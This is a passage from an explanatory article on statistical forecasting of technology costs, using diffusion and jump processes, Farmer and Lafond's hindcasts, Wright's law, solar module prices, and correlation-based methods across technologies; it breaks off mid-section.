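# Forecasting technological progress under diffusion and jump processes

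## Progress as a random process

Technological forecasting means estimating how the cost or performance of a technology will change. Some methods treat that change as a random process, in which a quantity moves partly by chance, under fixed rules of probability. In a diffusion process, the quantity moves continuously, and its randomness comes from many small changes around a steady trend. In a jump process, most of the movement comes in discrete steps, as when a new manufacturing method suddenly halves a price. Forecasters disagree about which process describes technology better. The answer affects how much they can rely on past data, including data from technologies with no obvious link to the one being forecast.

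### A price series and its logarithm

The price of solar modules, meaning the panels alone without installation or other equipment, is a convenient example. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) covers the years since 1975, corrects for inflation, and combines three sources, joined at 2004 and 2010. Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023) lists an earlier version of the series in 2021 dollars. A watt of capacity cost $115.28 in 1975, $15.00 in 1985, $5.66 in 2000 and $0.27 in 2021.

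In dollars, 87% of the fall in solar panel prices came in the first ten years. The price dropped by $28.55 between 1975 and 1976 and by less than five cents between 2020 and 2021, but the percentage falls were much closer, at 25% and 15%. Prices tend to fall proportionally, by about a fifth each time the world's installed solar capacity doubles, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*.

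Forecasters work with the natural logarithm of the price because it turns equal proportional changes into equal distances. A halving subtracts 0.69 from the logarithm whether the price falls from $100 to $50 or from 20 cents to 10. Yearly changes in the logarithm can be added up over time, whereas percentage changes have to be compounded, and a forecast of the logarithm can never imply a negative price. The two scales nearly agree for small changes (a change of −0.05 is a fall of about 5%) but differ substantially for large ones.

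The logarithm of the solar price fell by 6.07 over the 46 years to 2021, an average of 0.13 a year. This average yearly change, −0.13, is called the drift, and it means that the price typically falls by about 12% a year. The changes vary from year to year, and their standard deviation, called the volatility, also happens to be about 0.13.

A shock is the part of a year's change that the drift does not account for. Between 1996 and 1997 the solar price hardly moved, but the drift would have lowered it, so there was an upward shock of 0.13. Between 2011 and 2012 the price fell from $1.77 to $0.95, a change of −0.62 in its logarithm, so the shock was −0.49, nearly four times the volatility. The price rose in only five of the 46 years.

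Drift and volatility are separate properties, and technologies differ widely in both. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) estimated a drift of −0.50 for the cost of transistors and −0.02 for the cost of milk in the United States. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has almost no drift, but it has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years.

Finance textbooks often use "drift" to mean the growth rate of the expected price, which exceeds the drift of the price's logarithm by half the square of the volatility. For solar modules, the difference is less than 0.01 a year.

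### Random walks and Brownian motion

The simplest random process with a drift and shocks is the random walk. Write x(t) for the logarithm of the price in year t, μ for the drift and n(t) for that year's shock. Then

x(t) = x(t−1) + μ + n(t).

The shocks average zero, and each is independent of the ones before it. A coin can generate an example: every year, leave the logarithm alone if the coin lands heads and subtract 0.26 if it lands tails. The average change is −0.13 and the standard deviation is 0.13, as for solar modules. Applying the rule year after year gives

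x(t) = x(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t),

so every past shock remains in the current price. This separates a random walk from a trend line with scatter around it, where a shock lasts one year and then disappears. After the steep fall of 2012, a forecaster who believed in a fixed trend line would have expected the price to return to the line. A forecaster who believed in a random walk would have started afresh from $0.95 and applied the drift from there.

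A random walk moves once a year, but nothing about technology requires yearly steps. Suppose that each year contains m steps, each with drift μ/m and a shock of standard deviation σ/√m, where σ is the yearly volatility. The square root appears because the variances of independent shocks add (variance is the square of the standard deviation). Twelve monthly shocks of 0.0375 therefore make up a yearly volatility of 0.13. As the steps become shorter and more numerous, the random walk approaches a continuous process:

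x(t) = x(0) + μt + σB(t).

Here B(t) is Brownian motion, which starts at zero. Its change over any stretch of s years has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s, and its changes over non-overlapping stretches are independent. With drift added, a path looks like a tilted stock chart and stays jagged however closely one zooms in. The path is also continuous, so a price that falls from $2 to $1 must pass through every value in between.

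Rolling dice instead of flipping a coin would lead to the same Brownian motion in this limit, as would any other source of small independent shocks with the same drift and volatility. The central limit theorem explains why: the sum of many such shocks approaches a normal distribution, whatever the distribution of each shock. Donsker's theorem extends this result from single sums to whole paths. This simplifies forecasting, because if progress is a diffusion with constant drift and volatility, those two numbers describe it completely.

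Researchers who study technology often use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a product among its users, as Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) do in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*. Here "diffusion" always means the random process, and "adoption" means the spread among users. A technology can improve by a diffusion process without being adopted, and adoption can grow quickly even when the technology's cost does not change.

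### Jumps

The mathematics of jumps begins with a rule for when they happen. In a Poisson process events occur at random moments, independently of one another, at a constant average rate. That rate, written λ, is the jump intensity, the expected number of jumps per year. Over t years the expected jump count is λt, and the probability of exactly k jumps is

e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. With an intensity of 0.1, or one jump per decade on average, a given decade has a 37% chance of no jump, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. The average wait for the next jump is ten years, and it remains ten years after a decade in which nothing has happened. Under this model a breakthrough is never overdue. The path of a Poisson process is a staircase: it counts events, so it climbs by one at each event and is flat in between.

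Breakthroughs differ in size, so a compound Poisson process draws the size of each randomly timed jump from a jump size distribution, which gives the possible sizes and their probabilities. The total change after t years is the sum of the jumps so far. A typical path has long level stretches and sudden drops of unequal height. If each jump halves the price and the intensity is 0.1 jumps a year, the logarithm of the price changes by 0.1 × −0.69 = −0.069 a year on average. A technology whose price falls by a little under 7% every year has the same long-run trend, but here the price does not change in about nine years out of ten.

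A jump-diffusion combines the two kinds of movement:

x(t) = x(0) + μt + σB(t) + (the sum of all jumps up to time t).

The path of a jump-diffusion process is jagged like that of a diffusion, but it occasionally jumps to a different level. The drift μ describes only the diffusion part, so the average yearly change of the whole process is μ plus the jump intensity times the average jump.

A Lévy process is a random process in continuous time that has no jumps at dates fixed in advance, whose changes over separate periods are independent, and whose changes over periods of equal length follow the same probability distribution. Every such process is the sum of a steady drift, a Brownian motion and a jump part. The jump part can be more general than a compound Poisson process, since it can have infinitely many tiny jumps in any interval. If technological progress meets these assumptions, whether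 it is gradual or sudden depends on how much of its movement comes from each part.

The solar price series gives some reason to doubt that the assumptions suit technology. The price fell by about 18% a year from 1975 to 1985, about 5% a year from 1985 to 2008, and about 19% a year from 2008 to 2021. This pattern does not refute a constant drift, because anyone can find contrasting periods in a random series by choosing the dates afterwards. But it is also what one would expect if the drift changed, or if a shock in one year tended to be followed by another of the same sign.

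### What makes a technology forecastable

These processes are all random, so none allows an exact prediction. A forecaster can instead give a range and its probability. Farmer and Lafond argue that a forecast needs at least error bars, because a single number can mislead planners when the uncertainty is large.

A forecast range has to be calibrated and should also be narrow. Ranges are calibrated if they contain the outcome as often as the forecaster claims, so about ninety of a hundred ranges with a stated probability of 90% should contain the true value. A forecast that solar modules will cost between a hundredth of a cent and a thousand dollars per watt is almost certain to be right but too wide to be useful. A range of a few cents is useful only if such ranges usually contain the true value. A technology's forecastability is how narrow a range can be while remaining calibrated.

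Because progress is proportional, the natural measure of a forecast range's width is the ratio of its top to its bottom. Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast that in 2050 solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours (trillion kilowatt-hours) a year and wind between 4 and 17, each with a probability of 90%. The top of the range is about 16 times the bottom for solar and about four times for wind. If both ranges are calibrated, wind is more predictable, although solar may well end up closer to its central estimate of 85 petawatt-hours than wind does to its own.

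A single forecast is not enough to judge a method, because a poor method can be lucky once, and the outcome will fall outside a good method's 90% range about one time in ten. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, which is one reason to test methods on dozens of technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did with 53. Jumps make this test harder, because their frequency and size determine how often a range that looks wide will fail badly.

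### Two ways to learn from another technology

People who doubt that one technology's history can inform forecasts of another often call the two unrelated. "Unrelated" can mean that neither technology influences the other, or that their shocks are uncorrelated, so that an unusually good year for one is no evidence of whether the same year was good for the other.

Statistical correlation is calculated from covariance, the average product of the two technologies' shocks in the same year. Covariance is positive if the shocks tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. Dividing it by the product of the two volatilities gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. If one technology has a volatility of 0.13, another has 0.20 and their covariance is 0.013, the correlation is 0.013 / 0.026, or 0.5.

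Either meaning can hold without the other. A recession can slow investment in two unrelated industries, so that their shocks are correlated even though neither industry influences the other. An advance in one field may also help another only ten years later, which leaves no correlation within a single year. Some pairs are hard to classify. Farmer and Lafond note that hard drives and transistors depend on different physics, but computers need both, and this couples their progress. Zero correlation also does not guarantee independence. If turbulent times make the shocks of two technologies larger, but in unrelated directions, the correlation is zero, yet a large shock to one makes a large shock to the other more likely in the same year.

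Changes in one domain can help forecast changes in another when both are exposed to the same shocks. If fog delays the first flight of the morning, passengers on the second have reason to expect a delay, though neither aircraft has affected the other. Energy technologies also share shocks. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) expect rising commodity prices to push up the installed costs of renewable power in the near term, which would be an upward shock to the costs of several technologies at once.

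Data from one domain can also inform forecasts in another when the two have similar parameters, even if their shocks are independent. A car insurer sets a new driver's premium using the records of thousands of other drivers. Their accidents will not cause the new driver's accidents or reveal when one will happen, but they show how often people of that age and experience crash. In the same way, forecasters can use the records of many technologies to choose a plausible drift, volatility or jump intensity for a technology with only a few years of data. Jump intensity is hard to estimate from a single history because it may contain one jump or none.

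An argument that two technologies are unrelated may therefore rule out shared shocks but not shared parameters. The insurer's method works best when accidents are independent, because a thousand drivers in the same pile-up provide little more information than one. But it requires the other drivers to resemble the new one, and forecasters have to defend the same assumption about technologies. Farmer and Lafond make a cautious version of this assumption, in which all technologies follow the same kind of random process but each has its own drift and volatility.

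## Forecasting one technology whose progress is a diffusion

Even if progress in a technology is a diffusion with constant drift and volatility, forecasters don't know those two numbers exactly and must estimate them from short records, often only 15 or 20 years long. Farmer and Lafond worked out how much less accurate this makes forecasts, then tested their answer on past technologies.

### Where the error comes from

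Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes in the logarithm of a price. The natural estimate of the drift μ is their average:

estimated drift = [x(t) − x(t−m)] / m.

The estimated drift depends only on the first and last prices, because the prices in between cancel out. To forecast the price τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the estimated drift to the logarithm of today's price. Converting the sum back to dollars gives a forecast of the median price.

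The actual logarithm will change by τ times the true drift, plus τ years of new shocks. The forecast error is the difference:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ).

The new shocks are independent and each has variance σ², so together they contribute τσ². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is σ²/m. Multiplying a quantity by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which makes the contribution of the drift error τ²σ²/m. Past shocks cause the error in the drift and future shocks cause the rest, so the two parts are independent and their variances add:

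expected squared error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m).

New shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the forecast error when the forecast horizon is as long as the period covered by the data. New shocks cause most of the error in shorter forecasts, and uncertainty about the drift causes most of it in longer ones.

The forecaster has to estimate the volatility σ too. Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the estimated volatility, which lets them compare calm technologies with turbulent ones. The expected square of this normalised error is

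(m−1)/(m−3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The first factor is needed because a small sample of past changes sometimes greatly understates the technology's volatility, and dividing by too small a volatility gives a very large number. For a forecast ten years ahead, five past changes give 2 × (10 + 20) = 60, and twenty give 19/17 × (10 + 5), or about 16.8. An unlimited record would give 10, all of it from future shocks.

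The errors also follow a known distribution, Student's t with m−1 degrees of freedom, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails when m is small. We can therefore use the formula to calculate a forecast range. If the estimated volatility is 0.15, the top of a 95% range ten years ahead is about 96 times the bottom with five past changes, 11 times with twenty, and still more than six times with unlimited data.

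A fixed trend line, unlike a random walk, would give a forecast range that hardly widened with the horizon. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

### Why monthly prices do not reveal the drift

If a forecaster has only ten years of data, collecting monthly or daily prices improves the estimate of volatility but not of drift. The economist Robert Merton explained why in 1980, when he was trying to estimate the expected return on the stock market.

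The estimated drift is the total change divided by the number of years, T. The shocks over T years have variance σ²T, and dividing the total change by T divides its variance by T², so the standard error of the drift is σ/√T. Observing prices more often over the same years does not reduce it. With a volatility of 0.15 and ten years of data, the standard error is 0.047.

That is a large error if the drift is −0.10. A 95% range for the drift would run from about −0.19 to −0.01, so ten years of data are compatible with a price that halves in less than four years or in about a century. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 225 years of data.

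Volatility is much easier to estimate than drift, because every change is evidence of how large changes usually are. The standard error of the estimate is roughly σ/√(2N) for N changes, or 0.034 with ten yearly changes and 0.010 with 120 monthly ones. In a typical month the drift lowers the logarithm by 0.008 while the shock moves it up or down by about 0.04, so a few years of monthly data show the size of the shocks clearly but reveal little about the drift.

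More frequent data can bring the factor (m−1)/(m−3) in the error formula close to one, but they don't change τ²/m, where m is still measured in years. For a ten-year forecast from five years of data, the normalised squared error would fall from 60 to about 30. Reducing it further requires either information from other technologies or a longer history, which may describe a technology that has since changed.

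### Testing the formula on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. They then ran hindcasts, in which they estimated the drift and volatility at each point in a record from the previous five changes, forecast every later year and measured the errors. This gave 8,212 forecasts, of which they mainly used the 6,391 that extended no more than 20 years ahead. They chose five changes because a short window leaves more years to forecast, although a longer one would have made each forecast better.

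The 6,391 forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their shocks. Long records also produce far more forecasts than short ones, and a single 79-year record, for American milk, supplies about a fifth of the total. About three quarters of the technologies are chemicals and metals, and the chemical data come largely from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond found similar results when they gave each technology equal weight and when they discarded a random half of the technologies. To account for the overlap between forecasts, they also simulated thousands of datasets with the same lengths as the real ones and checked whether the real errors fell within the simulated spread.

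The errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed each year's shock to carry over partly into the next:

n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t−1),

where the v's are independent and θ is the autocorrelation parameter. If θ is positive, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Shocks then offset each other less often, and over long horizons the variance of the errors rises by a factor of about (1+θ)²/(1+θ²). A value of 0.63 makes this factor 1.9, and with it the model matched the errors at nearly all horizons.

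When Farmer and Lafond measured autocorrelation directly, their estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, rather than 0.63. Errors simulated with 0.25 were too small to match the real ones. Much of the measured autocorrelation may come from yearly averaging rather than from technology. Many of the records are yearly averages, and averaging an ordinary random walk over each year alone produces a θ of about 0.27.

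Something else must therefore account for the rest of the excess error, and a changing drift is an obvious candidate. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to match the errors, so it reflects whatever made them large. This makes it safer to treat 0.63 as a correction to the width of forecast ranges than as a measurement of how one year's shock affects the next. Using the autocorrelation to adjust the central forecasts improved them by only a few percent.

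Fitting a parameter to the same errors it is meant to explain also risks overfitting, which *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* lists among the common faults of energy forecasts. The risk is limited here because Farmer and Lafond fitted only one parameter, θ, to thousands of forecasts at 20 different horizons. If the errors had not grown with the horizon at the rate the model predicts, no value of θ would have matched them all.

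Heavy-tailed shocks were another possible explanation for the excess errors. Farmer and Lafond simulated such shocks and found that they mainly increased errors at short horizons, whereas the excess in the real data persisted at long ones. They concluded that there was little evidence of heavy tails. However, the test is not very sensitive. With five past changes, the benchmark Student distribution is itself heavy-tailed, and a 15-year record may not contain a rare jump.

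### Breaks, selection and the speed of improvement

A more basic objection is that trends change. Several of the 53 records contain structural breaks, points at which the drift shifts, and the model has no term for them. Farmer and Lafond reply that the hindcasts include these breaks, so the measured errors and the ranges based on them already reflect their effect.

One of Farmer and Lafond's tests supports this reply. Forecast errors fell steadily as they lengthened the window of past data from four changes to 16, about as fast as a constant drift would imply. If drifts changed often, old data would mislead, and lengthening the window beyond some point would make forecasts worse. So breaks seem too rare or too small to make old data useless. But the ranges account for breaks only on average, so they will be too wide for a technology whose trend holds and too narrow for one whose trend is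 about to break. The forecaster does not know which case applies.

The selection of technologies is harder to defend. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A technology that became cheaper for a decade and then more expensive could fail this test, and forecasts for it would have been among the worst. The 13 excluded technologies include crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year over the 20 years of data. The measured errors therefore apply to technologies that go on to improve over the long run, which a forecaster can only presume. Even in this favourable sample, progress at long horizons tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

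Selection also affects another of their results, that faster improvement goes with higher volatility. A straight line fits the relationship closely:

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in the logarithm of cost).

By this line, a technology with a drift of −0.02 has a volatility of about 0.035, and one with a drift of −0.50 has a volatility of 0.40. Farmer and Lafond suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations. Part of the pattern arises because technologies were included only if their improvement was statistically significant, and slow, volatile technologies rarely pass that test. Corn, with a drift of −0.02 and a volatility of 0.17, did not. Fast, steady technologies would have passed easily, but the data contain none, so at least that half of the relationship appears to be real. As a result, the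 technologies that improve fastest also have the widest forecast ranges.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law was originally Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters use the name more broadly for any cost that falls exponentially with time. The random walk with drift is Moore's law with shocks added. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of work on statistical models of this kind.

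The main alternative is Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, which dates from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles. If z(t) is the logarithm of cumulative production, then

x(t) − x(t−1) = ω × [z(t) − z(t−1)] + shock,

where ω is a negative number that measures how strongly cost responds to experience. For solar modules it is about −0.38, which means that each doubling lowers the price by 23%.

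*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows why Moore's law and Wright's law usually give the same forecast, although the first depends only on time and the second only on cumulative production. If the logarithm of cumulative production grows by a constant r each year, Wright's law reduces to a random walk with drift ωr, and the formula for its forecast error reduces to σ²(τ + τ²/m).

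Cumulative production grows smoothly in most of the data, partly because adding up many years of output evens out the fluctuations. When output grows by about 10% a year with a volatility of 0.10, the volatility of cumulative production is only about 0.02. Cumulative production is therefore hard to distinguish from the passage of time.

Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws in hindcasts for 51 technologies, nearly all of them from Farmer and Lafond's dataset. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though it had the large advantage of using actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. In 2008, Alberth had found experience curves far superior to time trends, but had measured horizons in doublings of production instead of years.

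Having to predict production can add a lot of uncertainty to a price forecast. Wagenvoort and colleagues give a range for solar generation in 2050 that spans a factor of 16, or four doublings. If cumulative production varied by the same factor and the price fell 23% with each doubling, the price at the low end of production would be nearly three times the price at the high end, before counting any shocks to cost.

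Wright's law is more useful than Moore's law to someone who can influence production. If experience causes costs to fall, a government can speed up progress by subsidising demand, an effect that Moore's law cannot represent. The correlation between cost and production does not prove that experience lowers costs, because lower prices also lead people to buy more. Lafond and colleagues cite technologies that improved substantially with hardly any commercial production, which suggests that experience is not always necessary. They also warn that their database comes from published experience curves, so it probably contains too many technologies that fit such a curve. When nobody plans to change the growth of production, they consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate for forecasting.

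### The solar forecast of 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 a watt in 2013. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from the 33 yearly changes since 1980, and used 0.63 for the autocorrelation. Data from other technologies affected the forecast only through the autocorrelation, though the hindcasts were their reason for trusting the forecast's range. They gave a probability of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

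For 2025, their formula gives a median of about $0.25 a watt and a 95% range from $0.05 to $1.27, in 2013 dollars. American prices in general rose by roughly 35% from 2013 to 2025, so in 2025 dollars the median is about $0.33 and the range is about $0.07 to $1.70.

Modules for small-scale projects in the United States cost an average of $0.27 a watt in mid-2025, according to the trade publication PV Tech. This is a little below the median. Tariffs make modules more expensive in the United States than in most other markets, so the typical world price was probably lower. Figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency, reported in PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, show that prices for all module types fell steeply between 2022 and 2025, then stayed roughly level until early 2026.

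The method correctly predicted a large fall, and if anything the price fell faster than its central forecast. The formula gave a probability of about 7% that modules would still be as expensive in 2025 as in 2013, but prices fell far below that level. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in ‘firm LCOE’* reports that by 2024 even a complete solar installation, including mounting, wiring and labour, cost an average of $0.71 a watt worldwide.

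However, this is weak evidence about calibration. The top of the range was about 26 times the bottom, so the range would have contained almost any price a reasonable person might have expected. Without the correction for autocorrelation, the top would have been about 11 times the bottom.

Later estimates for solar show how slowly drift estimates improve. Lafond and colleagues obtained −0.12 using 41 years of data, and the series from 1975 to 2021 gives −0.13. Both are close to the earlier estimate of −0.10, which had a standard error of 0.026. Yet over 12 years, a drift of −0.13 instead of −0.10 lowers the forecast price by 30%.

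The recent levelling-off may mean that the trend has ended. Dardour and colleagues think that the costs of solar and onshore wind power have begun to stabilise as the technologies mature, and they expect slower declines until 2035. Module prices alone are not yet enough to confirm this. With a drift of −0.12 and a volatility of 0.15, a year of flat prices is less than one standard deviation from the drift. Even if the old drift were known exactly, prices would have to stay flat for more than six years before their average change differed from it by two standard errors. With the correction for autocorrelation, this would take about 12 years.

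## When shocks to different technologies are correlated

In a diffusion with known drift and shocks that are independent from year to year, one technology's past doesn't help to predict another's next shock. This is true even if the two technologies tend to have good and bad years together, with a correlation of 0.99 between their shocks within each year.

Correlation of this kind links only shocks that happen at the same time. Next year's shock to technology A is correlated with next year's shock to technology B, but it is independent of every earlier shock to either technology. Its expected value is therefore zero whatever B's history looks like. Once B's shock for that year has been observed, it can be used to estimate A's shock for the same year.

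Autocorrelation within each technology makes little difference, because a forecaster can estimate the carried-over part of a shock from the technology's own record.

Most other uses of correlation require a stable covariance, meaning that the shocks will move together as much in the future as they did in the past. A stable covariance helps when a forecaster already knows, or is willing to assume, something about the other technology's shocks in the same years, but it does not make the next shock predictable.

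### Using a known change in another technology

Suppose that last year's price for B is available but the price for A has not yet come out. If the shocks are normally distributed, the best estimate is

expected change in A = μ_A + b × (change in B − μ_B), where b = ρσ_A/σ_B.

Here ρ is the correlation between the shocks to A and B, and b is the average shock to A per unit of shock to B. Once the shock to B is known, the shock to A has a standard deviation of σ_A√(1−ρ²).

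If both technologies have a drift of −0.10, the volatility is 0.15 for A and 0.20 for B, and the correlation is 0.6, then b is 0.45. If the logarithm of B's price fell by 0.40, its shock was −0.30 and the expected shock to A is −0.135. A's price is therefore estimated to fall by 21%, compared with 10% from drift alone. Knowing B's shock reduces the standard deviation for A from 0.15 to 0.12, which is 80% of its original value. Halving the standard deviation would require a correlation of 0.87.

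This helps much less with a long forecast. A forecast that runs from A's last known price to ten years after the missing one contains eleven years of shocks. Knowing B's price removes about a third of the variance of one year's shock, which narrows the forecast range by less than 2%.

The same formula gives a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of one technology for an assumed path of another. Over τ years,

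expected change in A = μ_A × τ + b × (total change in B − μ_B × τ),

with a standard deviation of σ_A√(τ(1−ρ²)). Only B's total change matters, not the route it takes. For example, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.58 and a volatility of 0.32 for hard drives, and −0.50 and 0.24 for transistors. If the correlation were 0.6, b would be 0.8. Suppose that the logarithm of transistor cost falls by 4.0 over ten years instead of the expected 5.0. The expected fall for hard drives then shrinks from 5.8 to 5.0, which makes them about 2.2 times as expensive as they would otherwise have been.

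The conditional range is 20% narrower than an ordinary one only because it leaves out the uncertainty about transistors. A forecaster who also has to predict transistors must include all of that uncertainty. The formula also describes what to infer from observing a slow fall in transistor costs, and causing a slow fall may have a different effect. For example, if better manufacturing equipment caused the correlation, a tax on transistors could raise their price without affecting hard drives.

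### Comparing and combining technologies

Many decisions depend on whether one technology will be cheaper than another. If the drifts are known, the difference between the logarithms of their prices after τ years has variance

τ × (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

A positive correlation reduces this variance, because shocks common to both technologies cancel out of the comparison. Assuming independent shocks, Farmer and Lafond calculated the probability that solar modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no drift. The two median forecasts cross after 11 years whatever the correlation, but the probabilities before and after that date depend on it. If the competitor has the same volatility as solar modules, 0.15, their method gives a 66% probability that solar is cheaper by 2030. A correlation of 0.6 would raise this to 74%, and one of 0.9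 to 90%. For 2018, before the medians cross, a correlation of 0.6 would lower the probability from 18% to 8%. Someone who assumes independence when the shocks are positively correlated will therefore be too unsure which technology will be cheaper.

Investing in two technologies reduces risk less if their shocks are positively correlated. Compared with putting all the money in one asset, dividing it equally between two with the same volatility reduces the standard deviation by 29% if they are uncorrelated, but by only 11% if their correlation is 0.6. This is a standard result of the portfolio theory Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. Unlike buying a share, which does not normally improve the company, buying a technology may make it cheaper.

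Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, added this effect to the portfolio problem. In their model, a buyer must meet a fixed demand with some mix of two technologies. Each technology follows Wright's law with a random shock added. The buyer chooses the mix that minimises

expected total cost + risk aversion × variance of total cost.

Learning favours concentrating production on one technology, while risk aversion favours dividing it. In one example, two technologies start at the same cost, and each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost of the first by 29% and the second by 38%. The second also has slightly larger shocks. When the shocks are uncorrelated, there are two locally optimal mixes, one with roughly 80% of production in the first technology and the other with roughly 80% in the second. Both are better than an even split. A small change in the second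 technology's learning rate is enough to change which mix is best.

When Way and colleagues raised the correlation, the best mixes became more specialised, because each technology offered less protection against a bad shock to the other. With a correlation of −0.1, there was a single best mix, and it was more diversified. The example shows that the best mix can depend on a correlation too weak to detect in a short record. It is no guide to how much anyone should diversify, because the parameters are invented and the shocks are very large.

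### Borrowing years from a longer record

A correlated technology with a longer record can also improve the estimate of drift, because the precision of that estimate depends on how many years the data cover. Stambaugh (1997) studied the same problem in finance in *Analyzing Investments Whose Histories Differ in Length*, with examples from emerging markets. He found that the histories of assets with long records also provide information about assets with short ones.

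Suppose there are ten years of data for A and fifty for B, both ending today. The logarithm of B's price fell by 0.10 a year on average over the fifty years, but by 0.14 a year over the last ten. If B's drift is constant, its recent shocks were probably favourable. If the technologies' shocks are correlated, A's probably were too, and A's ten-year average exaggerates its drift. The correction is

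adjusted drift of A = A's ten-year average + b × (B's fifty-year average − B's ten-year average).

With equal volatilities and a correlation of 0.6, b is 0.6 and the correction is 0.024. An average of −0.12 for A becomes −0.096.

Lynch and Wachter (2008), in *Using Samples of Unequal Length in Generalized Method of Moments Estimation*, give a general formula for the precision of such estimates. If the volatilities and the correlation are known, and m_A and m_B are the lengths of the records, it reduces to

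variance of A's estimated drift = (σ_A²/m_A) × [1 − (1 − m_A/m_B) × ρ²].

In the example, the variance falls from 0.100σ² to 0.0712σ², so the standard error falls by about 16%. B's forty extra years of data help about as much as four more years of data for A would. Even an infinitely long record for B would reduce the standard error by only 20%. In a ten-year forecast for A, the typical error falls by only about 7%, because the correction doesn't reduce the error from future shocks.

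The correction does not improve the estimate for A if the correlation is zero, because b is then zero, or if the records are equally long, because B's two averages are then the same. If the forecaster assumes a correlation of 0.6 but the true correlation is zero, the correction adds B's random fluctuations to the estimate for A. The variance rises to 0.1288σ², and the standard error is 13% larger than if the forecaster had ignored B. Assuming a correlation of 0.6 helps only if the true correlation is above 0.3.

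Estimating b from the ten shared years is safer than guessing it, but less effective than knowing it. With the estimated b, the variance is about 0.079σ² if the true correlation is 0.6, and 0.111σ² if it is zero.

A change in drift would cause a larger error. If B's progress has permanently accelerated, the method treats the acceleration as a run of favorable shocks and corrects A's drift for them, though they never happened. In the example, this would make the estimate of A's drift 0.024 too high and A's forecast price 27% too high after ten years. More data from B's slower period would not reduce this error.

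Lynch and Wachter also assume that the reason years are missing is unrelated to what happened in them. They cite emerging markets as a possible exception, since a country's earlier returns may influence when it joins the list. Technology records may have a similar problem if analysts start collecting prices only after a technology begins to improve quickly.

### Why correlations are hard to estimate

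Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies form 53 × 52 / 2 = 1,378 pairs, each with its own covariance. Most of the records contain fewer than 20 yearly values. If two uncorrelated technologies have 15 yearly changes in common, their estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.27, and about one such estimate in twenty will be above 0.5 or below −0.5 by chance. Among 1,378 such pairs, about 69 would appear correlated. Some pairs have no years in common. For example, most of the chemical records end by 1972, and the DNA sequencing costs begin in 2001.

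When there are more technologies than years of data, the estimated covariances also imply that some combinations of technologies have no risk. This is an artefact of the short records, but a program that minimizes portfolio risk would select those combinations.

One remedy is a factor model, which attributes all correlation to a few common influences. With a single factor,

shock to technology i = L_i × f + own shock,

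where f is the year's common shock, scaled to have a variance of 1, and L_i measures how strongly technology i responds to it. The own shocks are independent, so the covariance between technologies i and j is L_i × L_j. The forecaster now has to estimate 53 values of L instead of 1,378 covariances.

Foerster, Sarte and Watson found in *Sectoral vs Aggregate Shocks* that common factors accounted for about 90% of the variability in the quarterly growth of American industrial production. This figure is for total production, in which the shocks to individual industries partly cancel out, so it overstates how closely any two industries move together. Foerster, Sarte and Watson also warn that a shock to one industry can spread through its suppliers and customers and look like a common shock. A factor model improves the estimated covariances but does not predict next year's f.

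Another remedy is shrinkage, which replaces each estimated correlation with a weighted average of the estimate and a fixed target, such as zero or the average correlation of all pairs. The target should get more weight when the records are shorter. For instance, giving equal weight to an estimate of 0.6 and a target of zero produces 0.3. In the example of the ten-year and fifty-year records, using 0.3 instead of 0.6 gives a variance of 0.0784σ² if the true correlation is 0.6, and 0.1072σ² if it is zero. Halving the correlation therefore keeps three quarters of the possible gain and reduces the possible loss by three quarters.

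Neither method corrects for a covariance that changes over time. Two technologies that use the same metal may have closely correlated costs while the metal is scarce and almost uncorrelated costs afterwards. A forecaster who measured their covariance during the shortage would then make conditional forecasts that were too narrow and would overestimate the risk of holding both.

### When one technology leads another

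Another technology's past does help to predict the next shock if its own shocks come first. Suppose that part of each shock to B reaches A a year later:

n_A(t) = c × n_B(t−1) + other shocks.

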